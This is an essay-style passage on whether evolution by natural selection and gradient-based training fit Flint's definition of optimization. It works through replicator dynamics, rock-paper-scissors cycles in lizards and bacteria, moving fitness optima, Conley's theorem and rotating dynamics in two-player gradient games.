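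However, an engineer can write down a loss without knowing where its minimum is, whereas writing down the relative entropy $D$ requires already knowing the ESS. $D$ can be used to prove that the population converges, but it does not measure how well any animal does.

### Rock-paper-scissors

With three strategies, each may beat one of the others and lose to the third. Let $r$, $p$ and $s$ be the shares of rock, paper and scissors. A winner gains $w$, a loser loses $l$ and a tie is worth nothing. The average payoffs are

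$$f_r = ws - lp, \qquad f_p = wr - ls, \qquad f_s = wp - lr,$$

and the mean payoff is $(w-l)(rp+ps+sr)$. The useful quantity is the product of the shares, $rps$. It is largest, at 1/27, when all three are equal, and relative entropy to that central mixture is $-\tfrac13\log(27\,rps)$. Adding the three growth rates gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log(rps) = \frac{w-l}{2}\left[(r-p)^2+(p-s)^2+(s-r)^2\right].$$

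The bracket is positive everywhere except at the centre, so the sign of $w-l$ decides what happens.

In the zero-sum game, $w$ and $l$ are equal and the product never changes. The population moves round a closed loop for ever. For example, a population with 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors has a product of 0.03, and its share of rock swings between about 18% and 52%. If someone changes the mixture to 60%, 30% and 10%, the product becomes 0.018, and rock now swings between about 9% and 67%. As with Flint's satellite, nothing brings the population back to its old loop, and no function of the shares can keep falling as it circles. (Two neural networks that train against each other can circle in a similar way.)

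In rock-paper-scissors, if a win adds 2 to fitness and a loss subtracts 1, the product of the three types' shares rises and the population spirals in to equal shares. This mixture is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), and the population returns to it after any push that leaves all three types present.

If a win is worth 1 and a loss costs 2, the product falls and the population spirals outwards. It becomes almost all rock, then almost all paper, then almost all scissors, and each phase lasts about twice as long as the one before. Strictly, this version still fits Flint's definition. Its target set is the edge of the state space, where at least one type is missing, and the product is the Lyapunov function. But the population never settles on one state in that set. The population's mean payoff is lowest at the centre, at −1/3, and its long-run average climbs towards zero, the highest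 possible value. So a population can fail to settle while its mean fitness improves, which is the reverse of hawks and doves.

The zero-sum loops are also fragile. With separate generations, the product shrinks slightly each generation, so the mixture spirals outwards in the same game. In a finite population, chance moves the mixture from loop to loop until one type dies out, and then the stronger of the remaining two takes over. Exact neutral cycles are therefore unlikely in nature, and the practical question is whether real cycles spiral in or out.

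### Lizards with three throat colours

Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males beat blue males in territorial disputes and hold large territories with many females, but they cannot watch all these females, so yellow males, which mimic females, sneak in to mate. Blue males guard their mates closely, so they lose fewer matings to yellow males. *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use in the color morphs of the European common wall lizard* calls this system one of the best studied of its kind, but reports no comparable differences between wall lizards of different colours.

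Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that the frequencies of the three colours had oscillated in a Californian population between 1990 and 1995. They estimated payoffs from field data, and according to *Multi-strategy evolutionary games*, the resulting model predicted the oscillations. The data cover little more than one cycle, so they could hardly show whether the oscillations spiral.

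Sinervo and three coauthors had much more data for a later study, *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* (Friedman, Magnani and colleagues, 2017). They used annual censuses of the original site up to 2013. In 1999 they had also released the offspring of laboratory crosses on three other rock outcrops. Orange gene variants made up 52% on one, yellow variants 56% on the second and blue variants 44% on the third. They then looked for the payoffs that best explained each year's change, using the replicator equation in yearly steps with random disturbances.

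The estimates confirmed the cycle, with yellow doing best against orange, blue against yellow, and orange against blue. But against each colour, males of that same colour did worst, so even blue males did better than orange ones in a mostly orange population. In the notation above, the loser's penalty $l$ is negative, so the game is well within the class that spirals inwards. Friedman and colleagues accordingly found a strong attractor with all three colours present.

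They also reproduced the observed oscillations of four to five years. Oscillations that spiral inward should die out unless something keeps disturbing them. In their full model, when a colour makes up a third of the population, its share the next year typically differs from the prediction by about 8 percentage points, which may be enough to sustain the oscillations.

The seeded outcrops were nearly a direct test of Flint's definition, because they started from different mixtures in the same year. They synchronized with the original population within ten generations. But Friedman and colleagues attribute this to the climate that all four sites shared, so the result doesn't clearly show that frequency dependence alone brings a population back. They also fitted their full model's 25 free parameters to about 65 year-to-year changes. The payoff cycle is well supported, but the strength of the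 attractor has weaker support.

### Bacteria on plates and in flasks

Some strains of *E. coli* carry genes for a toxin and for immunity to it. The toxin kills sensitive bacteria. Resistant mutants survive, but their resistance interferes with taking up nutrients, so they grow more slowly than sensitive cells. They still grow faster than the toxin producers, because carrying the toxin genes slows the producers' growth. Producers therefore beat sensitive cells, sensitive cells beat resistant ones, and resistant cells beat producers.

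In 2002 Benjamin Kerr and three colleagues tested whether such a trio can coexist. In liquid, their resistant strain grew 0.59 times as fast as the sensitive strain and 1.91 times as fast as the producer. They kept all three together for a week, or about 66 generations, under three conditions, with three replicates of each:

- On static plates, the bacteria grew on a solid surface. Each day the researchers pressed the plate onto velvet and pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which preserved the pattern of patches.
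- On mixed plates, they pressed the old plate onto the velvet several times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern.
- In flasks, the bacteria grew in shaken liquid.

All three strains stayed abundant on the static plates. In the flasks, the sensitive strain and the producer both fell below the detection limit and only the resistant strain remained. The mixed plates gave much the same result as the flasks, so the loss of the two strains was due to mixing rather than the liquid. Repeats with other starting proportions and arrangements had the same outcomes.

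The flasks reached the same end state from several starting points, but that state did not have the highest growth rate. The sensitive strain grew fastest of the three but disappeared. In a simulation of the well-mixed case, the producer first drove the sensitive strain to extinction, and the resistant strain then outgrew the producer.

Photographs of the static plates showed resistant cells advancing into producer patches and producers into sensitive ones. Whether such a plate has a small target set depends on how one describes its state, because the map of patches keeps changing while the list of surviving strains stays the same. A week is too short to show that the three strains would continue to coexist, and Kerr's group stopped because sensitive cells had begun to evolve resistance. In their simulation with local interactions, the three types coexisted for at least 10,000 turnovers of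 the grid over a wide range of settings.

In *Antibiotic-mediated antagonism leads to a bacterial game of rock–paper–scissors in vivo*, Kirkup and Riley reported a similar cycle among bacteria in the intestines of mice. Some other researchers remained unconvinced, according to The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors*.

### Yeast that loses to its ancestor

In these examples the competing types live at the same time. In 1983 Paquin and Adams reported a more surprising case, in which a lineage of yeast growing on scarce glucose improved at every step but ended up worse than its own ancestor. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, doubt that the strains in that experiment were ancestor and descendant. Paquin and Adams counted four successive takeovers in 245 generations in one kind of yeast and six in 305 in another. But even the strongest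 beneficial mutation known under such conditions, with an advantage of about 30%, would need at least 150 generations to take over a population the size of theirs. Several lineages were therefore probably growing side by side, as in Lenski's flasks.

Buskirk and colleagues found a better case among about 600 yeast populations that had evolved for 1,000 generations. They took clones from one population at the start, at generation 335 and at generation 1,000, and competed them in pairs. The middle clone was 3.8% fitter than the first, and the last was 1.2% fitter than the middle one. But the last clone often lost to the first, though it would have been about 5% fitter if these advantages had added up.

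The cause was a virus that lives inside the yeast cells. The original virus made its host produce a toxin and protected the host against it. By generation 335 the virus in this population no longer made its host produce the toxin, and by generation 1,000 it no longer protected the host. The last clone was therefore vulnerable to the toxin its ancestor still made. When Buskirk and colleagues removed the virus from the ancestor, the last clone beat it by 4.3% at every starting frequency.

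Selection had acted on both the yeast cells and the viruses inside them. It favoured yeast with beneficial mutations in their own genes, and viruses that had lost the toxin. Within each cell, these viruses outcompeted the original virus without measurably helping or harming their host. Losing immunity did the yeast no harm while no neighbouring cell made the toxin. Of the 142 populations that the group tested, about half had lost some or all of their ability to kill, and about 10% had lost both killing and immunity. But the researchers worked out the full sequence of reversals in only one population.

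Greig and Ono (2021), in *Failure to progress*, present the result as confirmation that natural selection can sometimes reduce fitness. Fitness did fall relative to the ancestor, but each takeover raised it relative to the yeast present at the time.

This case also differs from rock-paper-scissors because the ancestor cannot simply return and restart a cycle. More toxin producers make more toxin, so the ancestor wins unless the last clone starts above a certain frequency. A mixture of the two can therefore reach either of two end states, depending on their starting shares.

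### When evolution maximizes anything

As mutation keeps supplying new types, each successful type may rank higher than the last on some fixed scale. *When Does Evolution Optimise?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 2008) gives the exact conditions for such a scale to exist.

The environment $E$ is everything outside an individual that affects its survival and reproduction, including other members of its species. The fitness $\rho(X,E)$ is the long-run growth rate that a few individuals of type $X$ would have in that environment. Once $X$ is established, it creates an environment $E_X$ in which its numbers neither grow nor shrink on average, so $\rho(X,E_X)=0$. A new type $Y$ can invade if $\rho(Y,E_X)>0$.

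An optimization principle is a function $\psi$ of the type alone that evolution maximizes, whatever set of types is possible. Metz and colleagues proved that one exists if and only if, for some function $\phi$ of the environment,

$$\operatorname{sign}\rho(X,E) = \operatorname{sign}\left[\psi(X)+\phi(E)\right].$$

Because an established type has zero growth, $\phi(E_X) = -\psi(X)$. Type $Y$ can therefore invade $X$ exactly when $\psi(Y)>\psi(X)$. Each replacement raises $\psi$ and lowers $\phi$, so the best possible type ends up in the worst environment that any type could live in. (The theorem sets aside genetic constraints of the kind that stop the fittest genotype, Aa, from taking over.)

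Their example of birds that compete for nest sites shows both effects. Suppose there are 100 sites, each breeding bird raises three young, and half of all birds survive the winter. The 100 breeders and their 300 young become 200 survivors. Half of these get a site at random, and the rest die. Each breeder leaves on average one breeder for the next year, counting itself if it survives. A mutant that raises four young leaves on average $5 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 1.25$ breeders, so it spreads. Once it has taken over, there are 250 survivors, the chance of getting a site is only 40%, and each breeder again leaves on average one. Evolution has increased the number of young per bird, but there are still 100 breeding birds and their growth rate is still zero.

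Microbes that compete for one nutrient under steady conditions give a similar result. The type that can live on the lowest concentration wins, so evolution makes the nutrient as scarce as possible. If crowding adds the same death rate to every type, $\psi$ is the growth rate in an empty environment, so this case is close to the theory of constant fitness.

Metz and Geritz (2016), in *Frequency dependence 3.0*, describe the same condition in terms of which types can invade which. An optimization principle exists if exactly one of any two unevenly matched types can invade the other, and if these invasions never form a cycle. In that case, $-\psi$ is a Lyapunov function for the sequence of types that take over.

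The examples above break this condition in different ways. Hawks and doves can each invade a population of the other. Neither the first nor the last yeast clone can invade the other while it is rare. Rock, paper and scissors form a cycle. None of these systems has an optimization principle, although hawks and doves do have a Lyapunov function, relative entropy. It depends on the shares of types that are already present, whereas $\psi$ would have to rank the types themselves.

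Metz and colleagues conclude that optimization principles are rare in nature, and that they are common in published models mainly because people build models that have them. Optimization methods still work rather well in practice. *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* attributes this to researchers having mostly tried the methods in situations where they apply. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) report that several later studies also found that evolution rarely optimizes.

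Metz and Geritz give another reason why evolution can look like hill climbing. When all competing types are very similar, the equations for each type's share of the population reduce to those for small, constant differences in fitness. Small mutations can therefore carry a population uphill for a long time. But the slope may depend on the population's current position, and two types may start to coexist near points where the slope is zero.

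### Does selection maximize fitness?

Biologists who study behaviour often treat animals as if they were trying to maximize their fitness. In his Formal Darwinism project, Alan Grafen tries to justify this practice by connecting equations for gene frequencies to the problem of choosing the best strategy. He shows that if every individual has the best available strategy, selection is not expected to change gene frequencies and no possible mutant would do better.

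The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that neither Grafen's results nor the modern reading of Fisher's theorem establishes a biologically significant maximization principle. He points out that such a principle could describe either the equilibrium under selection or the direction of change, and could concern either the mean fitness of the population or the fitness of individuals.

In the Hawk–Dove game, both claims about the mean are false, because the mean payoff falls and settles at half its highest possible value. The claim about individuals at equilibrium is true, since hawks and doves both earn 0.5 there and no animal could do better by changing its strategy. This is the most defensible version of the view that organisms maximize fitness. But each strategy is best only in the environment the population creates, and the equilibrium need not maximize any function of the shares. The claim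 also does not imply that selection will bring a population to equilibrium. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, no individual could do better when all three shares are equal, but a population that starts anywhere else never reaches that point.

Samir Okasha also rejects the general claim but accepts that selection is to some degree an optimizing process. Birch thinks optimality models remain useful for generating hypotheses. He suggests looking for maximization principles that hold under stated conditions, then showing that those conditions held when a particular trait evolved. For the nesting birds, a biologist would have to show that no type has an advantage in the contest for sites before predicting that selection maximizes the number of young.

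## Selection in a changing environment, and where to draw the system's boundary

Competition within a population can keep it from settling, as in rock-paper-scissors, and so can changes outside it. When the weather, the food supply or another species changes, different traits become the fittest, and selection pushes the population in a new direction. Whether this still counts as an optimizing system depends partly on whether the system's state includes the surroundings.

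### A moving optimum

Suppose fitness depends on one trait, such as beak depth, and is highest at an optimum $\theta$. Selection moves the population's average, $x$, towards the optimum at a rate proportional to the distance between them, $dx/dt = k(\theta - x)$, where $k$ is the response rate. If the optimum is fixed, the squared distance $(\theta-x)^2$ always falls and the population converges on the optimum.

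Now let the optimum move at a constant speed $v$. The lag $y = \theta - x$ obeys

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = v - ky, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y(t) = \frac{v}{k} + \left(y_0 - \frac{v}{k}\right)e^{-kt}.$$

With $v = 0.02$ and $k = 0.1$ per generation, the lag settles at $v/k = 0.2$. A population that starts on the optimum is about 0.13 behind after ten generations, and its fitness drops as it falls behind. The squared distance from the optimum is therefore no longer a Lyapunov function. Instead, the squared difference between the lag and its final value, $(y - v/k)^2$, always falls.

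*Adaptive evolution of molecular phenotypes* (Held, Nourmohammad and Lässig, 2014) uses a model from which $k$ can be derived. An individual with trait value $z$ has fitness $f^* - c\,(z-\theta)^2$. Apart from mutation and chance, the population's average moves at a rate equal to the slope of fitness times the variance $G$ of the trait, so $k = 2cG$. Stronger selection or more variation therefore shortens the lag but cannot remove it. If $c = 0.5$ and $G = 0.1$, then $k = 0.1$, and a lag of $y = 0.2$ lowers the population's fitness by $cy^2 = 0.02$.

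A wandering optimum is easier to follow than one that keeps moving in the same direction. If the optimum takes a random step of about 0.02 each generation, the typical lag is only about 0.045, because many of the steps cancel. Held and colleagues studied optima that wander around an average value and optima that jump at random times. In both cases the lag lowers the population's fitness, and they call this reduction the adaptive load.

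### Beaks on Daphne Major

*Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches* (Grant and Grant, 2002) reported on selection in two species on Daphne Major, a small Galápagos island where the Grants had marked and measured birds every year since 1973. During a drought in 1976–77, medium ground finches with deep beaks survived better than small birds. During another in 1984–86, selection on beaks was in the opposite direction. *PRG Abstracts*, a collection of summaries of the Grants' papers, gives changes in the food supply as the apparent cause both times.

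Over the whole study, selection on the medium ground finch favoured larger and smaller size equally often. In the cactus finch it repeatedly favoured large bodies and never favoured small beaks. Selection acted on body size about once every three years in both species. It usually shifted a trait's average by less than 0.15 standard deviations and rarely by more than 0.5. The Grants found a statistically significant change in the next generation 15 times, eight in the medium ground finch and seven in the cactus finch.

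They could predict each of these responses fairly well by multiplying the strength of selection by the trait's heritability, the share of its variation that parents pass on. Across ten cases, the predicted and observed changes had a correlation of 0.83. But nobody could have predicted in 1973 what the birds would look like in 2001, because that depended on the weather in between. The medium ground finch's beaks got smaller, then sharply larger, then slowly smaller again. They also became more pointed in the mid-1980s and stayed that way for the next 15 years, so the reversals did not simply undo earlier changes.

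The link with food makes a moving optimum the better explanation for the reversal, although selection would also have reversed if chance had carried the finches past a fixed optimum. A later episode supports a moving optimum too. By 2003 the island had about 350 large ground finches, which ate the fruits that large-beaked medium ground finches also relied on. Very little rain fell in 2003 and 2004, both species declined drastically, and selection then acted strongly against large beaks in the medium ground finch.

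The arrival of these competitors counts as a change in the environment if the system is only the medium ground finches, but as part of the system's own motion if it includes all the island's finches. The choice of boundary also matters for interbreeding. The variance in the cactus finch's beak shape more than doubled between 1973 and 2001, from 0.43 to 1.03, largely because the species occasionally bred with medium ground finches. The incoming genes are a perturbation if the system is the cactus finch alone, but not if it includes both species.

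### Seascapes and fitness flux

Biologists often picture fitness as height on a landscape that populations climb. If the heights change over time, they call the landscape a fitness seascape. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* credits the idea to David Merrell and its formal development to Ville Mustonen and Michael Lässig.

*From fitness landscapes to seascapes* (Mustonen and Lässig, 2009) explains that the effect of a seascape depends on how fast it changes. A substitution occurs when a new genetic variant replaces an old one throughout the population. In a fixed landscape, a population eventually reaches an equilibrium where harmful substitutions, which spread by chance, are as common as the beneficial ones that repair them. If the peak moves slowly, beneficial substitutions outnumber harmful ones because the population keeps having to catch up. If the peak moves so fast that selection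 changes direction several times during a single substitution, which variants spread depends little on where the peak is, and the population stops following it.

In the slow case the population keeps adapting, though its mean fitness need not rise. To measure this adaptation, Mustonen and Lässig (2010), in *Fitness flux and ubiquity of adaptive evolution*, multiply a variant's current advantage, $s$, by the rate at which its share $x$ is changing. The result is the fitness flux, and its total over a period is

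$$\Phi = \int s\,\frac{dx}{dt}\,dt.$$

In a fixed landscape, $\Phi$ is the height at the end of the path minus the height at its start. In a seascape, $\Phi$ leaves out changes in height that the population did not cause. Price found the same separation in Fisher's theorem.

For the trait that lags 0.2 behind its optimum, the slope of fitness is $2cy = 0.2$ and the average moves by 0.02 per generation, so the flux is 0.004. The peak's movement lowers fitness by the same amount each generation, so after 1,000 generations the population is as far below the peak as before, although the cumulative flux is 4.

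Mustonen and Lässig argue that the difference in fitness between populations at different times has no unambiguous definition. Adding the same amount to every type's fitness in one year would not change any type's share of the population, so we cannot tell from the population's evolution whether that year's seascape was higher overall than the last. The flux avoids this problem because it compares only types alive at the same time.

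They also prove a theorem that covers mutation, chance and any pattern of changing selection. For a population of size $N$,

$$\left\langle e^{-N\Phi + \Delta H}\right\rangle = 1,$$

where the brackets denote an average over possible histories. $H$ is the logarithm of how much likelier a population's state is than it would be under mutation and chance alone, and $\Delta H$ is the change in $H$. Because the exponential function curves upwards, it follows that $N\langle\Phi\rangle \ge \langle\Delta H\rangle$. Once the probabilities of the different states have stopped changing, the right-hand side is zero, so the average flux cannot be negative. It is zero at equilibrium and positive if selection keeps changing. (It can be negative for a while when a population shrinks.)

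The flux $\Phi$ depends on the population's history as well as its state, so it is not a Lyapunov function with its sign reversed, even though it keeps growing. If beaks grow in one drought, shrink in the next and end at their original size, both changes add to the flux and it ends higher than it began, as a car's odometer does after a round trip.

Mustonen and Lässig apply these ideas to genomes. In fruit flies, they report a positive flux, with $N\Phi$ of order 10 per substitution. But when they compared the sites where one regulatory protein binds to DNA in two yeast species, they found that gains and losses in fitness were almost equally common, as they would be in a fixed landscape. Other groups now try to measure the seascape itself. Gao, Lee and Barton (2025), in *Inferring fitness seascapes from evolutionary histories*, estimated changing selection on HIV within individual patients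 and found that the benefit of escaping the immune system's T cells declines as the T cell response approaches its peak.

### Adding the environment to the state

When the optimum moves, the rule of motion for $x$ depends on time. If the state also includes the optimum, the rule no longer depends on time, and one can look for an attractor in the larger space.

When the optimum moves steadily, every pair $(x, \theta)$ approaches the line $x = \theta - 0.2$ and keeps moving along it forever. If a push to either the trait or the optimum takes the pair off the line, the pair returns. The combined system therefore has a small target set, but in every state in that set the population is 0.2 behind the optimum.

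If the optimum moves back and forth regularly, the trait and optimum together approach a closed loop. With $k = 0.1$ and a cycle of 20 generations, the trait swings about 30% as far as the optimum and turns back about four generations after it. For the randomly changing optima that Held and colleagues studied, the joint distribution of trait and optimum settles, although no single path does.

Adding the environment to the system restores an attractor in these models, but all the convergence comes from the population's response. The target set has to include every state the environment keeps returning to, so it is small only in the trait's direction.

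The environment may also respond to the population. *What is computational neuroscience?*, a series of blog posts by Romain Brette, gives the example of bees' colour vision and the colours of the flowers they visit, which are adapted to each other. Brette concludes that optimization is a weak metaphor for evolution because the criterion changes during the process. He argues that treating survival or reproduction as a fixed criterion does not explain why species differ or why some have brains, because that criterion is the same for all species.

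His argument works against the idea that evolution maximizes something specified in advance. It does not rule out an attractor. Suppose flower colour $a$ and the bees' preferred colour $b$ each move towards the other:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = q\,(b-a), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = p\,(a-b).$$

The squared difference $(a-b)^2$ always falls, so the two colours come to match. But $pa + qb$ never changes, so the colour they settle at depends on their starting values. If $p = q$ and someone shifts the flowers by one unit, flowers and bees end up matching again half a unit from their original colour. The target set therefore contains every matching pair, rather than one particular colour.

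Viruses evolve away from antibodies while antibodies follow them. In a model like this one, the gap closes only if the antibodies evolve faster. *Host-Pathogen Coevolution and the Emergence of Broadly Neutralizing Antibodies in Chronic Infections* points out that a constant average binding strength between them can mean that selection is absent, or that both sides are evolving rapidly and cancelling each other out. A system that is still evolving can therefore appear to be at rest if only the average is recorded.

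### The whole biosphere

The reader of Flint's essay who proposed roughly stable communities as evolution's target set was describing evolution on the largest scale. The state is the arrangement of all matter on a planet, and the basin of attraction is every arrangement that contains living things. For example, a predator that eats all its prey dies out too, and the remaining animals are in balance. The reader added that many such balances are possible, so evolution happened to reach one that included intelligence, without intelligence being its target.

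Whether this target set is small depends on how strictly one reads "roughly stable". The definition compares the target set with the basin, and every state in the basin already contains life, so the target set doesn't count as small just because living worlds are a minute fraction of all the ways to arrange a planet's atoms.

On a strict reading, the target set contains only worlds where the same species persist in similar numbers for a very long time. That set may well be small, but there is little evidence that life tends towards it. Lenski's bacteria were still gaining fitness after 60,000 generations in almost constant conditions, and the finches on Daphne Major changed within decades. On a loose reading, species may evolve and replace one another as long as the community does not collapse. Most living worlds then qualify most of the time, so the target set is nearly as large as the basin.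 Flint discounted the universe's drift towards maximum entropy for the same reason.

Anyone using the proposal also has to decide whether the target set includes a dead planet, since the number of living things on it is stable at zero. If it does, sterilizing the Earth would bring the system into the target set. If it doesn't, a large enough disaster takes the system out of its basin. Flint uses the second description when he defines an existential catastrophe as life on Earth moving beyond the rim of its basin.

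Any system that settles down ends up in one of its own stable states, just as billiard balls end up at rest. We therefore learn little from the claim that life tends towards stable communities unless we can specify those communities in advance.

### Weights, data and code

The same choice arises in training. The simplest description includes only the parameters, or weights, and treats the data and the program as fixed. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint rejects this description and insists that the state of a computer running gradient descent is the physical arrangement of its atoms, so that the system includes whatever does the optimizing. The basin is then every arrangement in which a working computer is running the algorithm, and the target set is every arrangement in which its memory holds the right answer.

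In Flint's square-root program, the line that computes the slope contains the number 2. If someone replaces that with a 3, the estimate goes to $\sqrt3$ and stays there. If someone changes the step size from 0.001 to 0.2, the estimate no longer settles on a root. The program never repairs either change, and Flint acknowledges that it is robust only to changes in its estimate.

Training data play the same role as the 2 in this program. Suppose gradient descent fits one number to 100 measurements by minimizing the average squared error, which gives their mean. The run returns to the mean if someone overwrites the current estimate, but adding 50 to one measurement permanently shifts the answer by 0.5. Similarly, a neural network in training recovers from many changes to its weights but learns to reproduce mistakes that someone introduces into the data.

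If the state includes the data, one can still define a target that survives such changes by counting any weights that fit whatever data the computer holds. As with the bees and flowers, the system then reaches a different match from the one it had before. If the system also includes engineers who notice the error and restore the data from a backup, it can recover the original answer. That larger system depends on the engineers just as Flint's house-building example depends on its builders.

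The environment therefore sets the target for a population's evolution, much as the data set the target for a training run. The main difference in these examples is that people keep the data fixed, while the rainfall and the competitors on Daphne Major can change.

| What the state includes | Proposed target set | Does the system return after a push? | Is the set small? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene frequencies, with constant fitness | Only the fittest type | Yes, if some of that type survive | Yes |
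| The trait, with a steadily moving optimum | The optimum's original value | No | Yes |
| The trait and the optimum | A fixed lag | Yes | Only in the trait's direction |
| The whole biosphere | Stable communities | Unclear | Depends on the meaning of "stable" |
| Weights, with fixed data and code | Minima of the loss | Usually | Usually |
| Weights, data and code | Minima of the original loss | After many changes to weights, but not after changes to data or code | Usually |

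### Conley's theorem

We would still face these choices if we asked only whether a system has a Lyapunov function. Conley's theorem, which Razvan recalls in *On Conley's Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems*, shows that every continuous flow on a compact metric space has one that decreases everywhere outside the chain recurrent states. *The fundamental theorem of dynamical systems* gives a similar result for processes that move in steps, such as gradient descent or a population with separate generations.

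The proof builds the function from the attractors. In Conley's sense, an attractor is a set that draws in all the states around it. The states outside its basin form its repeller. For each attractor, one can construct a function that is 0 on the attractor, 1 on the repeller, and falls along every path from the repeller towards the attractor. A flow on a compact space has at most countably many attractors, so one can number them and add up their functions, giving each much less weight than the one before. The sum falls at every state that lies between some attractor and its repeller. Conley showed that the remaining states are exactly the chain recurrent ones.

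Constructing the function requires knowing the attractors, so it only restates where the system goes and contains no information about a goal.

The theorem is also hard to reconcile with Flint's requirement that the system be physically complete. In classical mechanics, as an isolated system evolves, any region of its full state space (the positions and velocities of all its particles) keeps the same volume. A basin of finite volume therefore cannot shrink into a target set of smaller volume. When friction stops the ball in the valley, the ball's own states contract, but its energy spreads among the molecules of the ground and the total volume stays the same. If the particles also have limited space and energy, the system eventually returns arbitrarily close to almost every state it starts from, so every state is chain recurrent and Conley's function need not fall anywhere.

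*Defining optimization* raises a related difficulty with ergodic systems, whose paths eventually spread out over the whole state space. It suggests that optimization may be a temporary property of a path. Another solution is to choose a description that leaves something out. The description could include only some of the variables, such as the ball's position and speed, or it could exclude the surroundings into which the system releases heat.

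### Dummy dimensions

Adding variables can also make a system look more like an optimizer than it is. The ideal satellite does not meet Flint's definition, but the satellite together with a cup of coffee in a kitchen on Earth does. The satellite contributes nothing to this result. The coffee approaches room temperature whatever its initial temperature, so the pair moves from a large set of states into a smaller one and returns there after someone reheats the coffee.

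Flint's measure of robustness has the same weakness, because it counts the dimensions along which one can perturb a system without changing its tendency. His square-root program has a variable that stores the current value of the loss. The program recalculates this value in every round and never uses it to update the estimate, so overwriting it does no harm, and the variable counts as an extra robust dimension. Adding a thousand more such variables would add a thousand more robust dimensions.

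One response is to count only perturbations that would have changed the outcome if the system had not corrected them. Overwriting the estimate passes this test, since the program would give the wrong answer if it stopped there, but overwriting the stored loss does not. For the satellite and the coffee, the test shows that the correction affects only the coffee. To apply the test, someone still has to say which outcome matters.

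### What does not depend on the description

Once the variables and the rule of motion are fixed, the attractors and their basins are facts about the system. Measuring the same variables on a different continuous scale does not change which states attract which others.

The size of a target set can depend on the scale used to describe the population. Suppose the target is any population in which the fitter of two types has a share above 99%. Measured by share, the target is 1% of the state space. Biologists also use the natural logarithm of the ratio of the fitter type to the other, which runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. On that scale, the target is everything above about 4.6, so it is infinitely long. A claim that a target set is small therefore needs a stated measure of size, unless the set is a single state or has fewer dimensions than the basin, as the line of fixed lag does.

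If a detailed description settles on a single state, every quantity that depends continuously on that state must settle too. So if one such quantity keeps changing, no fuller description can have settled. The finches' beaks changed repeatedly over 30 years, so a description of Daphne Major that included every plant, seed and bird on the island would not have settled in that time. But a constant quantity doesn't show that the fuller description has settled, because an average can stay constant while the populations behind it evolve, as the antibodies and viruses show.

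## Gradient training with no fixed loss

Gradient flow and gradient descent lowered the loss, or something close to it, because each run had a single fixed loss. Some training has two losses, where lowering one raises the other, or a loss that depends on a second network that is also learning. Training can then follow a path on which no quantity keeps falling, even when every gradient is calculated exactly.

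### One product, two directions

The simplest case has two numbers, $x$ and $y$. One update rule changes $x$ to lower the product $xy$, and another changes $y$ to raise it. In continuous time,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x.$$

The only rest point is the origin, which is a Nash equilibrium because neither side could do better there by changing only its own number. The squared distance from the origin, $x^2+y^2$, changes at the rate $-2xy+2xy=0$, so the pair circles the origin for ever at its starting distance. As in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, no function of the state can keep decreasing and the system does not recover from a push, so it fails Flint's definition.

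Finite steps make this worse. If both updates use the current values, each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by $1+\eta^2$. With a step size of 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% a step. A lap takes about 63 steps and adds 37% to the distance, and after 1,000 steps the pair is about 145 times as far from the origin as it began. A small enough step stops the overshooting in an ordinary valley, but in this game every step size gives an outward spiral. Ian Goodfellow used the game in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) to show that gradient descent on two losses may never approach an equilibrium.

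*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) showed that the exact update rule matters. If each step updates $x$ first and then uses its new value to update $y$, the pair stays bounded but still doesn't converge. It moves around an ellipse because $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ stays constant. Another rule calculates the gradients at the point where the ordinary step would lead, then applies them from the original position. Each step then multiplies the squared distance from the origin by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, which is 0.9901 for a step size of 0.1. The squared distance is now a Lyapunov function and the origin attracts every starting point, although the two losses are the same as before.

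### The match with zero-sum selection

Selection can follow nearly the same equations. Suppose individuals from two populations meet and each shows heads or tails. The one from the first population wins a unit of fitness from the other if they match, and loses one if they don't. Let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of heads in the two populations, and let $a=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $b=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. The replicator equation gives

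$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2(2q-1) \approx b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -2(2p-1) \approx -a,$$

where the approximations hold near an even mixture. This is the $xy$ game run in the opposite direction. Further out the loops are no longer circles, but $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ stays constant, like the product of the three shares in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors.

*From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) proves that in a zero-sum evolutionary game, the replicator equation brings almost every population back arbitrarily close to its starting mixture, infinitely often, if and only if some equilibrium contains all the types. Otherwise some types die out. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves recurrence for a family of learning rules that includes the replicator equation, so the cycling comes from the game more than from any one rule.

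The outward spiral has the same cause in both settings. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) explains that the exact path curves around the equilibrium, while a finite step follows the tangent and ends slightly further out.

### A part that descends and a part that rotates

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, gave a general way to tell descent from rotation. Put each player's gradient of its own loss into one long vector, $\xi$, so that training moves the parameters along $-\xi$. Let $H$ be the matrix of derivatives of $\xi$. If $\xi$ were the gradient of a single function, $H$ would be the matrix of that function's second derivatives, which is symmetric because the order of differentiation makes no difference. Every matrix is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric part,

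$$S = \tfrac12(H+H^{\mathsf T}), \qquad A = \tfrac12(H-H^{\mathsf T}).$$

If $A$ is zero everywhere, the players have separate losses but together perform gradient descent on one function, the potential. If $S$ is zero everywhere, $\tfrac12\|\xi\|^2$ stays constant. In the $xy$ game, $\xi = (y,-x)$, so $S$ is zero and $\tfrac12\|\xi\|^2$ is half the squared distance from the origin.

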